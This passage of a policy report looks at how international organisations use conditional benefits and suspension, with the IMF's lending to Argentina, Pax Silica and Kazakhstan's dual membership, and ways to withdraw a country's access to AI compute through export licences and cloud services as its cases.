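The IMF's largest shareholders sometimes have reasons to protect a borrower. In *Lending Credibility* (2002), the political scientist Randall Stone measured how long the IMF withheld money from 26 post-communist countries in the 1990s after their governments broke its conditions. The IMF resumed lending sooner to countries that received more American aid. In a 2004 article, Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and again found that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. He measured these ties by American aid, membership of institutions linked to former colonial powers, and voting at the United Nations.

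Aid is an imperfect measure, because donors may favour governments that are more willing to reform. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland partly avoided this problem in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) by studying temporary members of the UN Security Council. These seats often rotate within a region, so they depend less on a country's economic policy. Across as many as 314 loans to 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, Security Council members received about 30% fewer conditions.

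Argentina's recent treatment fits the pattern, since the United States supported Milei with its own money and the Board waived two large misses. But Argentina was also meeting its budget targets, and the IMF has granted waivers to governments less close to the United States. Milei's predecessor, Alberto Fernández, was not a US ally, but the IMF's list of documents on Argentina includes requests for waivers at the third and fourth reviews of his programme, and the Board completed both reviews.

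### Why a lender keeps paying

By April 2026 Argentina owed the IMF more than $57 billion, or 34.5% of the IMF's outstanding loans, according to MercoPress (2026). If the IMF withheld a tranche and Argentina then defaulted, the IMF would lose far more than it had saved. A lender in this position has a reason to keep paying whether or not the borrower complies.

The pressure grows as old loans fall due. In 2026 Argentina was due to pay the IMF about $4.5 billion in principal, interest and charges, and to receive about $1.9 billion. In 2027 the figures are roughly $7.9 billion and $1.8 billion. The new tranches therefore help Argentina repay its old loans. The IMF's 2022 loan to Argentina, about $44 billion, had already been used mainly to refinance one from 2018.

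Argentina has used this leverage before. On 9 September 2003 it missed a payment of almost $3 billion to the IMF during talks on a new loan. The two sides agreed on terms the next day, and Argentina paid.

A large debt weakens the IMF's threat to stop lending, but it does not leave the borrower free to ignore the conditions. Few governments stay in default to the IMF for long, because other lenders usually will not lend to them until they have settled. Argentina defaulted in 2003 but paid within days, and in other years it has paid the IMF more than it received.

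### Technical compliance and the last tranche

Governments can also meet a target without achieving its purpose. Part of the improvement in Argentina's reserves in mid-2025 came from borrowing, including a $2 billion loan from international banks to the central bank and $1.5 billion in bonds. The programme allowed this, but Argentina has to repay borrowed dollars, and they are weaker evidence that it can earn dollars itself.

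Argentina reported an overall budget surplus of 0.2% of GDP for 2025, but this left out interest on bonds that pay all their interest at maturity. IMF staff calculate that including the inflation-adjusted part of this interest would turn the surplus into a deficit of about 0.8%. The performance criterion covers the budget before interest, so Argentina did not breach it. Some benchmarks require little actual change. Argentina met one on taxes by presenting a plan to simplify them, which did not yet change what anyone paid.

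After the last tranche, IMF staff can keep monitoring a country that still owes a lot, but they have no further payment to withhold. Borrowers can also end the lending relationship by repaying early, as Argentina did in January 2006 with its entire debt of about $9.5 billion. Argentina then refused the IMF's regular economic reviews for about a decade. Every member has a duty to accept these reviews, but Argentina kept its seat throughout.

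### Do the reforms last?

Critics of conditionality argue that reforms last only when the government wants them. The study by Ivanova and colleagues supports this view. Political instability, powerful interest groups and weak bureaucracies made programmes more likely to fail, while the number of conditions and the effort of IMF staff made little difference.

Argentina's record since 2025 fits this pattern. Milei wanted a balanced budget anyway and met the budget targets at every review. He cared less about reserves, because buying dollars could have weakened the peso and slowed the fall in inflation, and he missed the reserves target twice. The 2025 loan was also Argentina's 23rd arrangement with the IMF, according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal, opening door to $1 billion* (2026), so many of the reforms made under earlier arrangements evidently did not last.

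Governments are often divided over reform. Vreeland, in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), argues that some leaders seek IMF conditions because they want reforms that their opponents at home would otherwise block. A tranche can then settle a domestic dispute that was already under way. Stone adds that programmes in post-communist countries helped bring down inflation where governments expected the IMF to enforce its conditions. He therefore blames weak enforcement for many of the failures that critics attribute to conditionality itself.

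Both sides are probably right about different governments. Money can speed up a reform that some people in power already support, as it seems to have done in Hungary under Magyar, but it is seldom enough to make a government do something that threatens its hold on office.

### What a club of states could copy

A club could copy several features of IMF lending. It could divide a benefit into parts, publish in advance what each part requires, and let the other members decide whether to release each part, without needing the recipient's consent. The EU's recovery fund already worked much like this. A club that is not responding to an emergency could also hold back more than the 40% that the IMF kept for later with Argentina.

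The borrower's need is harder for a club to reproduce. Governments usually come to the IMF when private lenders are too expensive or have stopped lending, so they accept quarterly figures, visits from foreign officials and limits on their budgets. A state that joins a club in good times can refuse such terms. Even a borrower in trouble may have other options, as Argentina had with the US Treasury and a credit line from China's central bank.

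The IMF also has an advantage because many of its conditions are numerical targets. Its staff can argue over what should count as reserves, but they can measure how far a country is from the target on a given day. Clubs that want to protect fair elections or independent courts have no comparable measure, so their members would have to agree on whether a government had complied before deciding whether to pay it.

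## Suspension across many organisations, and how the cases compare

Famous cases of suspension may not be typical, because an organisation that takes no action against an offender attracts little attention. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have therefore searched news reports and archives for every exit, voluntary or forced, from 534 international organisations since 1914. They count only formal bodies with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three members, which excludes informal clubs such as the G8.

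*Good to know exiting an international organization* (2026), an overview on the political science website Good Authority, reports 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, including the few permanent expulsions. Almost 70% followed political backsliding, the overview's term for coups, seriously flawed elections or large losses of democracy and human rights. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined.

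### Which offenders lose their rights

Most offenders keep all their rights. In *The Punishment Phase*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) counted between 55 and 105 instances of backsliding a year from 1980 to 2007, of which about two a year (roughly 2–4%) led to suspension. Many of these offences were fairly mild, because the definition of backsliding includes states of emergency and any worsening of a country's human rights scores. Still, a government planning to break the rules had little reason to expect suspension.

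Written rules on suspension make less difference than one might expect. Of 229 founding charters examined, 77 allowed suspension. Eighteen combined a suspension clause with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for backsliding. Other organisations had done so without a suspension clause.

The 2014 paper also compares backsliders that organisations suspended or threatened to suspend with those they left alone. It argues that organisations pick out grave offenders, weaker states and countries they have suspended before, although only two countries in the sample were repeat offenders. Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations seemed less likely to be suspended or threatened with suspension, but the effect was not statistically significant.

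A later article, *Credible Commitments?* (2019), covers 1980 to 2010 and finds that members protect geopolitically important states, especially those rich in oil. Large organisations and those with demanding voting rules also suspend less, because more governments can block a decision. Having a large economy or alliances with regional powers also protects offenders, according to Good Authority, while organisations with more democracies among their members suspend more readily.

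Voting rules alone are a poor guide, however. Hardt and Sasley's *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations* (2018) lists 13 suspensions between 1991 and 2014, at least nine of them for coups. The table shows these suspensions alongside the rules from their *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (2018).

| Organisation | Rule for suspending a member | Suspensions, 1991–2014 |
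|---|---|---|
| African Union | Peace and Security Council, by consensus | 10 |
| Arab League | Unanimity minus one | 2 |
| Organization of American States | Two-thirds of members | 1 |
| European Union | Unanimity minus one to find a breach, then a qualified majority | 0 |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Consensus of leaders | 0 |

The Arab League and the EU have similar rules, yet the League suspended both Libya and Syria within nine months in 2011. It suspended Syria even though Lebanon and Yemen voted against it. The number of offences also differs between regions, with far more coups in Africa than in Europe. But ASEAN did not suspend Thailand when its army took power in 2014.

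The EU is generally willing to impose penalties. Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Multilateral Sanctions Facilitated through International Organizations*, count 168 sanctions that went through the EU from 1945 to 2005, against 11 each for the African and American bodies. Presumably almost all of the EU's sanctions were aimed at non-members, which have no vote on them.

### What suspension does to a country

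Suspension can harm a country beyond the loss of its seat if investors and other organisations take it as a warning. In a conference draft, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested this with a commercial firm's political risk ratings, which run from 0 (riskiest) to 100 (safest). They compared each country with itself between 1984 and 2017, and controlled for backsliding and war. A country's score was 2.7 points lower, or 18% of a standard deviation, in years when an organisation suspended it. A narrower score for investment risk, out of 12, was 0.28 points lower, though this result was not statistically significant in a second type of model.

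The damage was concentrated in poorer countries and in regimes between democracy and autocracy. The effect on political risk was also larger when the suspending organisation had more democratic members.

Some of the 2.7 points is probably due to the coup rather than the suspension. The rating includes up to six points for keeping the army out of politics and another six for democratic accountability, so a coup lowers it directly. The control for backsliding is a yes or no, which treats a coup the same as a one-point worsening on a five-point human rights scale. If organisations mostly suspend the worst offenders, as the 2014 paper argues, the true effect of suspension is smaller than 2.7 points.

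The draft also finds that suspended countries are more likely to face later sanctions from the UN Security Council and others. In April 2012, for example, ECOWAS, the African Union and the organisation of French-speaking countries suspended Guinea-Bissau after a coup, and UN sanctions followed in May. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that condemnation by a country's peers makes it easier for others to act. This is plausible, but in Guinea-Bissau all these bodies were reacting to the same coup, and regional bodies may move faster than the Security Council. The draft also does not count UN sanctions that came before a suspension, which removes some cases that would weaken the link.

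They expected suspension to change little within the suspended country, and found no significant effect on its democracy score, the time until its next election or the intensity of civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended countries, which they attribute mainly to the crisis that led to the suspension. Their explanation for the lack of effect is that rulers often gain a lot personally from breaking the rules, and a bad reputation does not harm them enough to make them stop. They could not test for smaller concessions, such as a transitional government or a promise to revise the constitution, because nobody has collected the data across countries.

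Almost 80% of suspended countries eventually return, according to Good Authority, but a country's return does not necessarily mean that the suspension worked. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023 under the same president, and the African Union readmitted Guinea under the officer who had led its coup.

Governments at least behave as if suspension harms them. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 when it faced suspension, much as Greece and Russia tried to leave the Council of Europe before it could remove them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret such exits as attempts to save face. The exits are also evidence that these governments valued their reputation more than membership.

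### The selection problem

All of these results are hard to interpret because organisations suspend countries that are already in trouble. These countries would probably have done worse than others even without suspension. This makes suspension look more damaging to a country's reputation, and less useful for restoring democracy, than it is.

The 2024 draft uses a two-stage model to try to correct for this. But the first stage predicts which countries break the rules, not which rule-breakers an organisation suspends. Oil, allies and voting rules affect the decision to suspend. The countries these factors protect from suspension also differ from suspended countries in other ways, and no one can observe how a suspension would have affected them.

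Studying only suspensions can understate the effect of threatening them, because governments that the threat deters are never suspended. In an invented example, 100 governments are tempted to break a rule and the threat of suspension stops 60 of them. The other 40 break it, the organisation suspends ten, and two of those back down. A study of only the suspensions would find a success rate of 20%, although the threat and the suspensions together changed the behaviour of 62 governments. The ten are also likely to be unusually stubborn, because the threat alone did not stop them.

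Hidden deterrence is possible, but the records don't establish it, because they would be the same if the 60 had never seriously considered breaking the rule. The 2014 paper recorded explicit threats as well as suspensions, which helps a little, but it cannot capture a general who decides against a coup after reading the rules. Since offenders so rarely faced suspension, deterrence was probably not strong in most organisations, though it may have been in those that punished coups consistently.

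### Why some organisations excluded Russia

Responses to Russia's invasion of Ukraine can be compared more directly, because many organisations were reacting to the same offence by the same state. Buscemi describes their reaction as almost unprecedented, with apartheid South Africa as the nearest parallel. Still, condemnation was much more common than suspension or expulsion. Kolarz, in *Prospects for Russia’s Exclusion from International Structures*, attributes this partly to how organisations make decisions and to the balance of political forces inside them.

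Burmester and von Borzyskowski, in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, follow more than 90 organisations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. They use event history models, which estimate the chance that an organisation takes its first step against Russia at a given time if it has not already done so. This keeps organisations that never acted in the analysis. They find that an organisation's authority and its members' preferences together shape whether it excludes Russia and in what form.

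This fits the contrast between the Council of Europe, where most members wanted Russia out and had the power to expel it, and the Kimberley Process, where Russia had allies and a veto. The study explains why organisations act, but not whether Russia changed its behaviour as a result.

### When members leave

A member can also threaten to leave, as Russia did in its dispute with the Council of Europe. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report an estimate that about 90% of such threats are never carried out. They count 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year across all organisations, with no recent increase. About half of the countries that leave eventually return.

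Governments are more likely to leave when their policies have diverged from other members', or when their power is declining and they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Many hope to change the organisation. In 2018, for instance, the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and dropped the plan once it had negotiated lower costs.

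According to *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025), when a country leaves an international organisation, risk-rating firms are more likely to downgrade it, other states sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

The 2026 brief finds that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger seem to be an exception, since they left ECOWAS and stayed in bodies that demanded less. Many organisations hardly ever use their strong powers, so a study of formal powers may miss what happens when an organisation uses them. Of two other studies cited in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, one found more withdrawals from organisations with greater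 authority and the other found no relationship between authority and withdrawal.

One departure does not usually lead to others, but it can when a powerful state leaves first. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed within five years.

The 2024 article used survival models to estimate how withdrawals affected the risk of collapse in 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. Withdrawals in general did not raise that risk, even when several members left, but the departure of founding members did. This is bad news for ECOWAS, because Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were all founders.

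More surprisingly, organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The article suggests that some reformed, some won the member back, and others found it easier to agree without it. A club that tolerates breaches because it fears losing a rich member may therefore be overestimating the danger. But the article counts an organisation as alive if it has three members and a secretariat and has held a full meeting in the past ten years, so an organisation could survive by this measure without achieving anything.

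### The cases side by side

| Case | What the club withheld | Who decided | Could the accused block it? | Outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 7: Hungary and Poland | Nothing; voting rights were at stake | Other member governments | With one ally | Would have kept market access | No formal warning; voters replaced both governments |
| EU funds: Hungary | Grants and loans | Council majority or Commission | No, but it could veto other business | No comparable source of grants | Partial concessions, then wide reform under a new government |
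| G8: Russia, 2014 | Seat at summits | The other seven | No | G20 and bilateral meetings | Kept Crimea |
| Council of Europe: Russia, 2014–2019 | Votes in the Assembly | Assembly majority | No | Kept its seat among the ministers | Regained its votes without concessions on Crimea |
| Council of Europe: Russia, 2022 | Membership | Two-thirds of ministers' votes | No | Needed little from the organisation | Continued the war and ignored judgments |
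| Kimberley Process: Republic of Congo, 2004 | Legal diamond exports | Chair, by written notice | In principle | Very poor | Met the conditions; readmitted in 2007 |
| Kimberley Process: Central African Republic, 2013 | Legal diamond exports | Consensus | In principle | Smuggling | Readmitted in 2024; smuggling continued |
| Kimberley Process: Russia, 2022 | Nothing | Consensus | Yes | Buyers outside the G7 | Never suspended |
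| African Union: eight countries since 2020 | Seat in the union | Peace and Security Council | No | Kept most trade and foreign ties | Two coup leaders won elections and readmission |
| ECOWAS: Mali and Niger, 2022–2024 | Trade and finance | Presidents of member states | No | Open borders elsewhere, Russian support | No elections; both left |
| ECOWAS: the Gambia, 2017 | Recognition, backed by force | Presidents of member states | No | Almost none | Defeated president left |
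| IMF: Argentina, 2025–2026 | Loan instalments | Executive Board | No | US and Chinese credit | Two waivers, then met a lower target |

### What separates stronger from weaker leverage

Whether countries complied depended most on how much the people in power would lose by doing so. Argentina and Congo could comply with little political damage, while Russia would have had to give up Crimea, and the rulers of Mali and Niger would have had to risk losing power. When leaders have little to lose by complying, even a small penalty can be enough, as when Ireland and Malta lost their Assembly votes over all-male delegations.

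Removing the accused state's veto makes a penalty faster and more likely, but does not make it effective. The G7, the African Union and, in 2022, the Council of Europe all acted within days or weeks, but none of them got the policy change it wanted. Congo, however, lost its exports and complied, under a scheme that normally requires consensus. A better voting rule raises s in the inequality c < p × s × L, but this helps little if L is small.

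The Kimberley Process shows the importance of outside options, since its certificates offered every member similar access. Congo had little to sell without them, while Central African miners could smuggle and Russia had buyers outside the G7. The comparison is imperfect because rebels also kept the Central African government from meeting some of the conditions, just as hostile presidents blocked court reform in Poland. Pressure on either government could not achieve much where others controlled what had to change.

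Benefits delivered in instalments give a club more leverage than a seat does, because the club can make demands before each payment. The EU gave up this advantage with Poland, and ECOWAS with Mali, by restoring everything at once. The IMF weakened it by granting Argentina two waivers.

Members can also have leverage over the club. Russia's diamonds, Argentina's debt to the IMF and Hungary's vetoes all meant that others stood to lose by being strict. This matches the statistical finding that oil and economic power protect offenders. Such leverage may be the hardest problem to solve by changing a club's rules.

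Mali fits this account badly. ECOWAS sanctions worked there within days in 2012, but similar ones failed in 2022. The later junta could turn to Guinea and Russia, which may explain the difference. The Gambia is unusual because troops were already crossing the border, so the case provides little evidence of what withholding benefits can do alone.

A dozen famous cases, four of them about Russia, can suggest these conditions but not prove them. The conditions also tend to occur together, because small, poor states usually have fewer outside options, fewer powerful friends and less that other members need. Like the larger datasets, the table leaves out governments that considered breaking a rule and decided against it.

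## Pax Silica: an AI coalition with few means of enforcement

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and it has grown quickly without defining its members' obligations to one another. Kazakhstan joined in June 2026 and three weeks later joined a rival organisation led by China. This alarmed American officials, but the declaration Kazakhstan had signed did not forbid it.

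### What the members signed

Seven countries signed the founding text at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Many joined around the time of a summit in Washington in late June. *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (Kemelova, 2026) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU.

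The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of shared aims, in which the signatories "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend". They come closest to accepting a duty where they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest the text comes to promising a benefit, but it does not define a trusted partner.

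The declaration has no provisions for suspension, expulsion, voluntary withdrawal or the removal of benefits. It also sets up no voting rule, secretariat or review system, so nobody is responsible for deciding whether a government has broken its commitments. The European Commission, which signed for the EU, confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

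A separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, has 35 signatories. They favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) describes signing the statement as a symbolic agreement with the United States on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision".

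### What a member could lose

Even without formal penalties, the United States could withhold benefits. According to Stanciuc, members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The State Department has also announced a training programme, developed with Stanford University, for engineers and entrepreneurs from member countries.

Much of the money has yet to arrive. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no records of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, but as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money.

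These delays leave the United States with some leverage, because it can still withhold what it has not yet paid. But the founding declaration does not tie any benefit to a member's conduct. Unlike an IMF borrower, which knows which target it has to meet before the next instalment, a Pax Silica member does not know what conduct, if any, would make it lose a share of the fund.

### The San Francisco Declaration

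On 15 November 2026 ten members, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, convened the meeting. In a press release quoted in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the State Department said the declaration gave the partners "a common baseline" and a way to put their principles into practice.

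The baseline consists of shared definitions. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms. The ten also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

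Agreed definitions could help with detection, the p in the inequality c < p × s × L, since governments can hardly accuse a member of leaking sensitive technology if they disagree about what counts as sensitive. But the definitions are broad, and the ten did not draw up a common list of controlled items or agree on binding export limits, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Two governments could accept the same definition and still disagree about whether it covers a particular machine.

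Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation that creates no automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Any specific measure will depend on what the participants decide later.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agreed to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperate on supply chains, investment security and the protection of technology | Not binding |
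| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Favour growth over strict AI regulation | Symbolic |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Use common definitions; work through five groups | Political; measures left for later |

Kazakhstan was not among the ten, but neither were most other members, including Germany and the Netherlands, so its absence is poor evidence of a punishment. According to 观察者网, the Financial Times expected those two, Sweden and the European Commission to sign later that week. Some EU governments worried that Washington's proposed rules were so broad that they could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

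### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington in late June. On 16 July, 29 governments, including Kazakhstan's, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered in Shanghai. The next day Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Xi Jinping at an AI conference in the city and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general.

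*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that officials settle such arrangements in advance. Kazakhstan may therefore have been planning to join WAICO when it signed in Washington. American officials either knew of the plan and admitted Kazakhstan anyway, or didn't know, apparently because they hadn't asked or hadn't received a straight answer. Either way, they didn't use the leverage they had while they could still refuse admission.

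On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with joining competing initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said, and it called the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It did not name China. The State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

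The Pax Silica Declaration had only 25 signatories, so at least ten of the 35 recipients of the warning had not signed it. For those ten or more, the warning worked as a condition of entry, which the United States could still enforce by refusing to admit them. Kazakhstan had already joined, so the warning was a new demand on an existing member.

### What happened after the draft letter

It is not publicly known whether Washington sent the letter, or how Kazakhstan answered if it did. A week after the leak, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position and could still change it. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still reported only that Washington was signalling that a country might not be able to be on both sides.

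Kazakhstan does not seem to have lost anything. On 22 October RUSI still counted it as the only country in both groups. A month earlier, the American consul general had said in an interview that relations had "never been stronger" (Kemelova, 2026, *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*). Diplomats often say such things, so the remark is weak evidence on its own.

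Kazakhstan's data-centre projects are a better guide. Firebird, an American developer that works with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed framework agreements in June for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. Madiyev says the site will run 100,000 advanced chips, at a planned cost of $10 billion. On 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, Firebird's local company and two Kazakh telecoms firms signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. The minister plans to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into service in 2027.

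The companies evidently did not expect Washington to cut Kazakhstan off, but an initial agreement between firms does not mean the US government has approved the chips. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence, and a similar delay in 2027 could be an unannounced penalty.

### Is dual membership a breach?

The case against Kazakhstan is that Pax Silica only makes sense if its members can trust one another with technology and supplies. Washington wants members to coordinate export controls, which mostly concern China. A member that also works with a Chinese-led organisation might pass on what it learns, or side with China in a dispute. China has already restricted exports of critical minerals in retaliation for American tariffs, so the United States has good reason to want suppliers that would not join in such restrictions.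 If Kazakhstan faces no consequences, other members may conclude that they can take the benefits without committing to the coalition.

Kazakhstan's defenders point first to its need for foreign technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by the American company Meta, and Google has agreed to run a cloud node in Astana. China supplies other parts of the system. RUSI argues that a country in this position needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. The Times of Central Asia adds that Kazakhstan has long avoided exclusive alignment with any bloc, and that this is its official foreign policy. American officials knew this when they welcomed Kazakhstan in June.

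Kazakhstan has the better argument on the text of the declaration, which does not mention other organisations. Its call for "reducing excessive dependencies" could even justify dealing with two suppliers. The American objection would be much stronger if Kazakhstan gave China access to protected technology or blocked a joint project at China's request. The Times of Central Asia similarly asks whether the WAICO commitments create competing expectations or affect specific Pax Silica projects. There is no public evidence that they have. Joining WAICO is probably a reason to watch Kazakhstan more closely, but not yet a breach.

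### What China's organisation asks of members

WAICO looks more like a conventional international organisation, with a founding agreement and a headquarters. Its members' obligations are less clear. In August The Times of Central Asia still treated Kazakhstan's duties under the agreement as an open question, and public reporting has not established whether WAICO can suspend or expel a member.

China could hardly demand loyalty from Kazakhstan, or tell it to leave Pax Silica, without inviting the criticism that China has made of the coalition. In November its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten signatories of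 building an "exclusive small circle".

China also has less reason to object. Kazakhstan's dual membership weakens an American coalition and does WAICO little harm, provided WAICO does not depend on keeping secrets from the United States. China could still put pressure on Kazakhstan through trade and investment, much as the United States could through chip supplies, and neither would need a membership rule to do it.

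### Setting conditions after admission

The United States could have asked Kazakhstan in June to stay out of rival organisations, but Kazakhstan might have refused, and Pax Silica would then have lost a useful member. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. A vague declaration made it easier to recruit Kazakhstan and European governments that were wary of American rules, although France has not been persuaded and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The vagueness became a problem when Washington wanted to hold a member to a specific commitment.

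Any penalty now would probably have to come from the United States alone. It convenes the meetings and could presumably stop inviting Kazakhstan, as the other seven G8 members did with Russia. No ally could veto this. But Kazakhstan could reply that it had broken no promise, and other members would see that the United States could add conditions after they had joined. Governments that already worry about their freedom to regulate might then become more cautious about sharing information or signing further documents.

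Leaving WAICO would also be difficult for Kazakhstan, which borders China, trades heavily with it and had just sent its president to the launch, so c in the inequality is fairly large. Both memberships are public, so p is close to 1. But s has been low so far, and the seat alone is worth too little to make L large.

The leak may have helped deter other Pax Silica members from joining WAICO. None of them had joined by late October, but this is weak evidence of deterrence, since many are American allies and few are likely to have wanted to join. Washington may also have obtained private assurances from Kazakhstan about how it would handle American technology, which would matter more than Kazakhstan's membership in WAICO.

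The ten San Francisco signatories could do this in a better order. Their working groups could decide what members must protect, and what they would lose by failing to, before the coalition hands out the fund's money or admits more governments to the inner group. Countries would then know the terms before joining. For Kazakhstan, the terms would come too late to be a condition of entry, and the benefit it would be hurt most by losing, American chips, depends on export licences that Washington can refuse without consulting Pax Silica.

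## How access to AI compute can be withdrawn

Countries such as Kazakhstan can obtain compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models) in several ways. How much compute a supplier can take back, and how quickly, depends on how the country obtained it.

### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What the supplier can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | Almost nothing, unless the chips have a remote lock | – |
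| Future chips and servicing | Shipments, spare parts, software updates | Shipments stop at once, but capacity shrinks over years |
| Rented cloud capacity | All of it | Minutes to days |
| Models hosted by their developer | All of it | Minutes |

Once chips are running in a country's own data centre, the owner can keep using them even if relations with the supplier break down, much as Hungary kept its vote in the EU. The chips lose value over time, because newer ones are faster and old ones fail. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 Nvidia chips, and attributed 59% of them to faults in the chips and their memory. Engineers can fix many such faults with a restart, but an owner who cannot buy replacements will eventually run short of working chips.

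A provider supplies rented computing capacity hour by hour and can stop before the next hour begins. Suppose a country owns 10,000 chips, rents another 10,000 and expects to buy 5,000 more each year. Ending the rental halves its capacity the same day. Stopping deliveries has no immediate effect, but after two years the country has the same 20,000 chips instead of 30,000. In both cases it keeps any models it has already trained.

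The location of the data centre complicates withdrawal. If an American company rents out chips in Kazakhstan, it can lock out its customers remotely, but the Kazakh government could seize the building. Capacity in a third country is safer for the supplier.

Access to a hosted model is the easiest to withdraw, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can close a user's account. It is also the easiest to replace. In June 2024 OpenAI gave users in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their software from its models. Within days, Chinese developers offered them free credits to switch. Users can also download open-weight models, though they still need chips to run them.

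### Export licences

The main legal tool is the American export licence. The United States claims authority over advanced AI chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because the factory uses American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, decides which destinations and customers need a licence and can attach conditions to it. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, if exporters certified that they met conditions including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States.

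The US Bureau of Industry and Security can revise, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. In May 2024 it revoked some of the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei. It can also impose a new licence requirement with immediate effect. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The decision hurt Nvidia as well as its Chinese buyers, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders.

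Revoking an export licence stops chips that have not yet shipped. After delivery, the US Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict resale or a change of use, and it can punish the owner by refusing to license more chips.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States came close to rationing advanced chips by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, left 18 close allies largely unrestricted. Most other countries would have received a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which a government could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. Industry and many partner governments objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime,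 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

### The rule of November 2026

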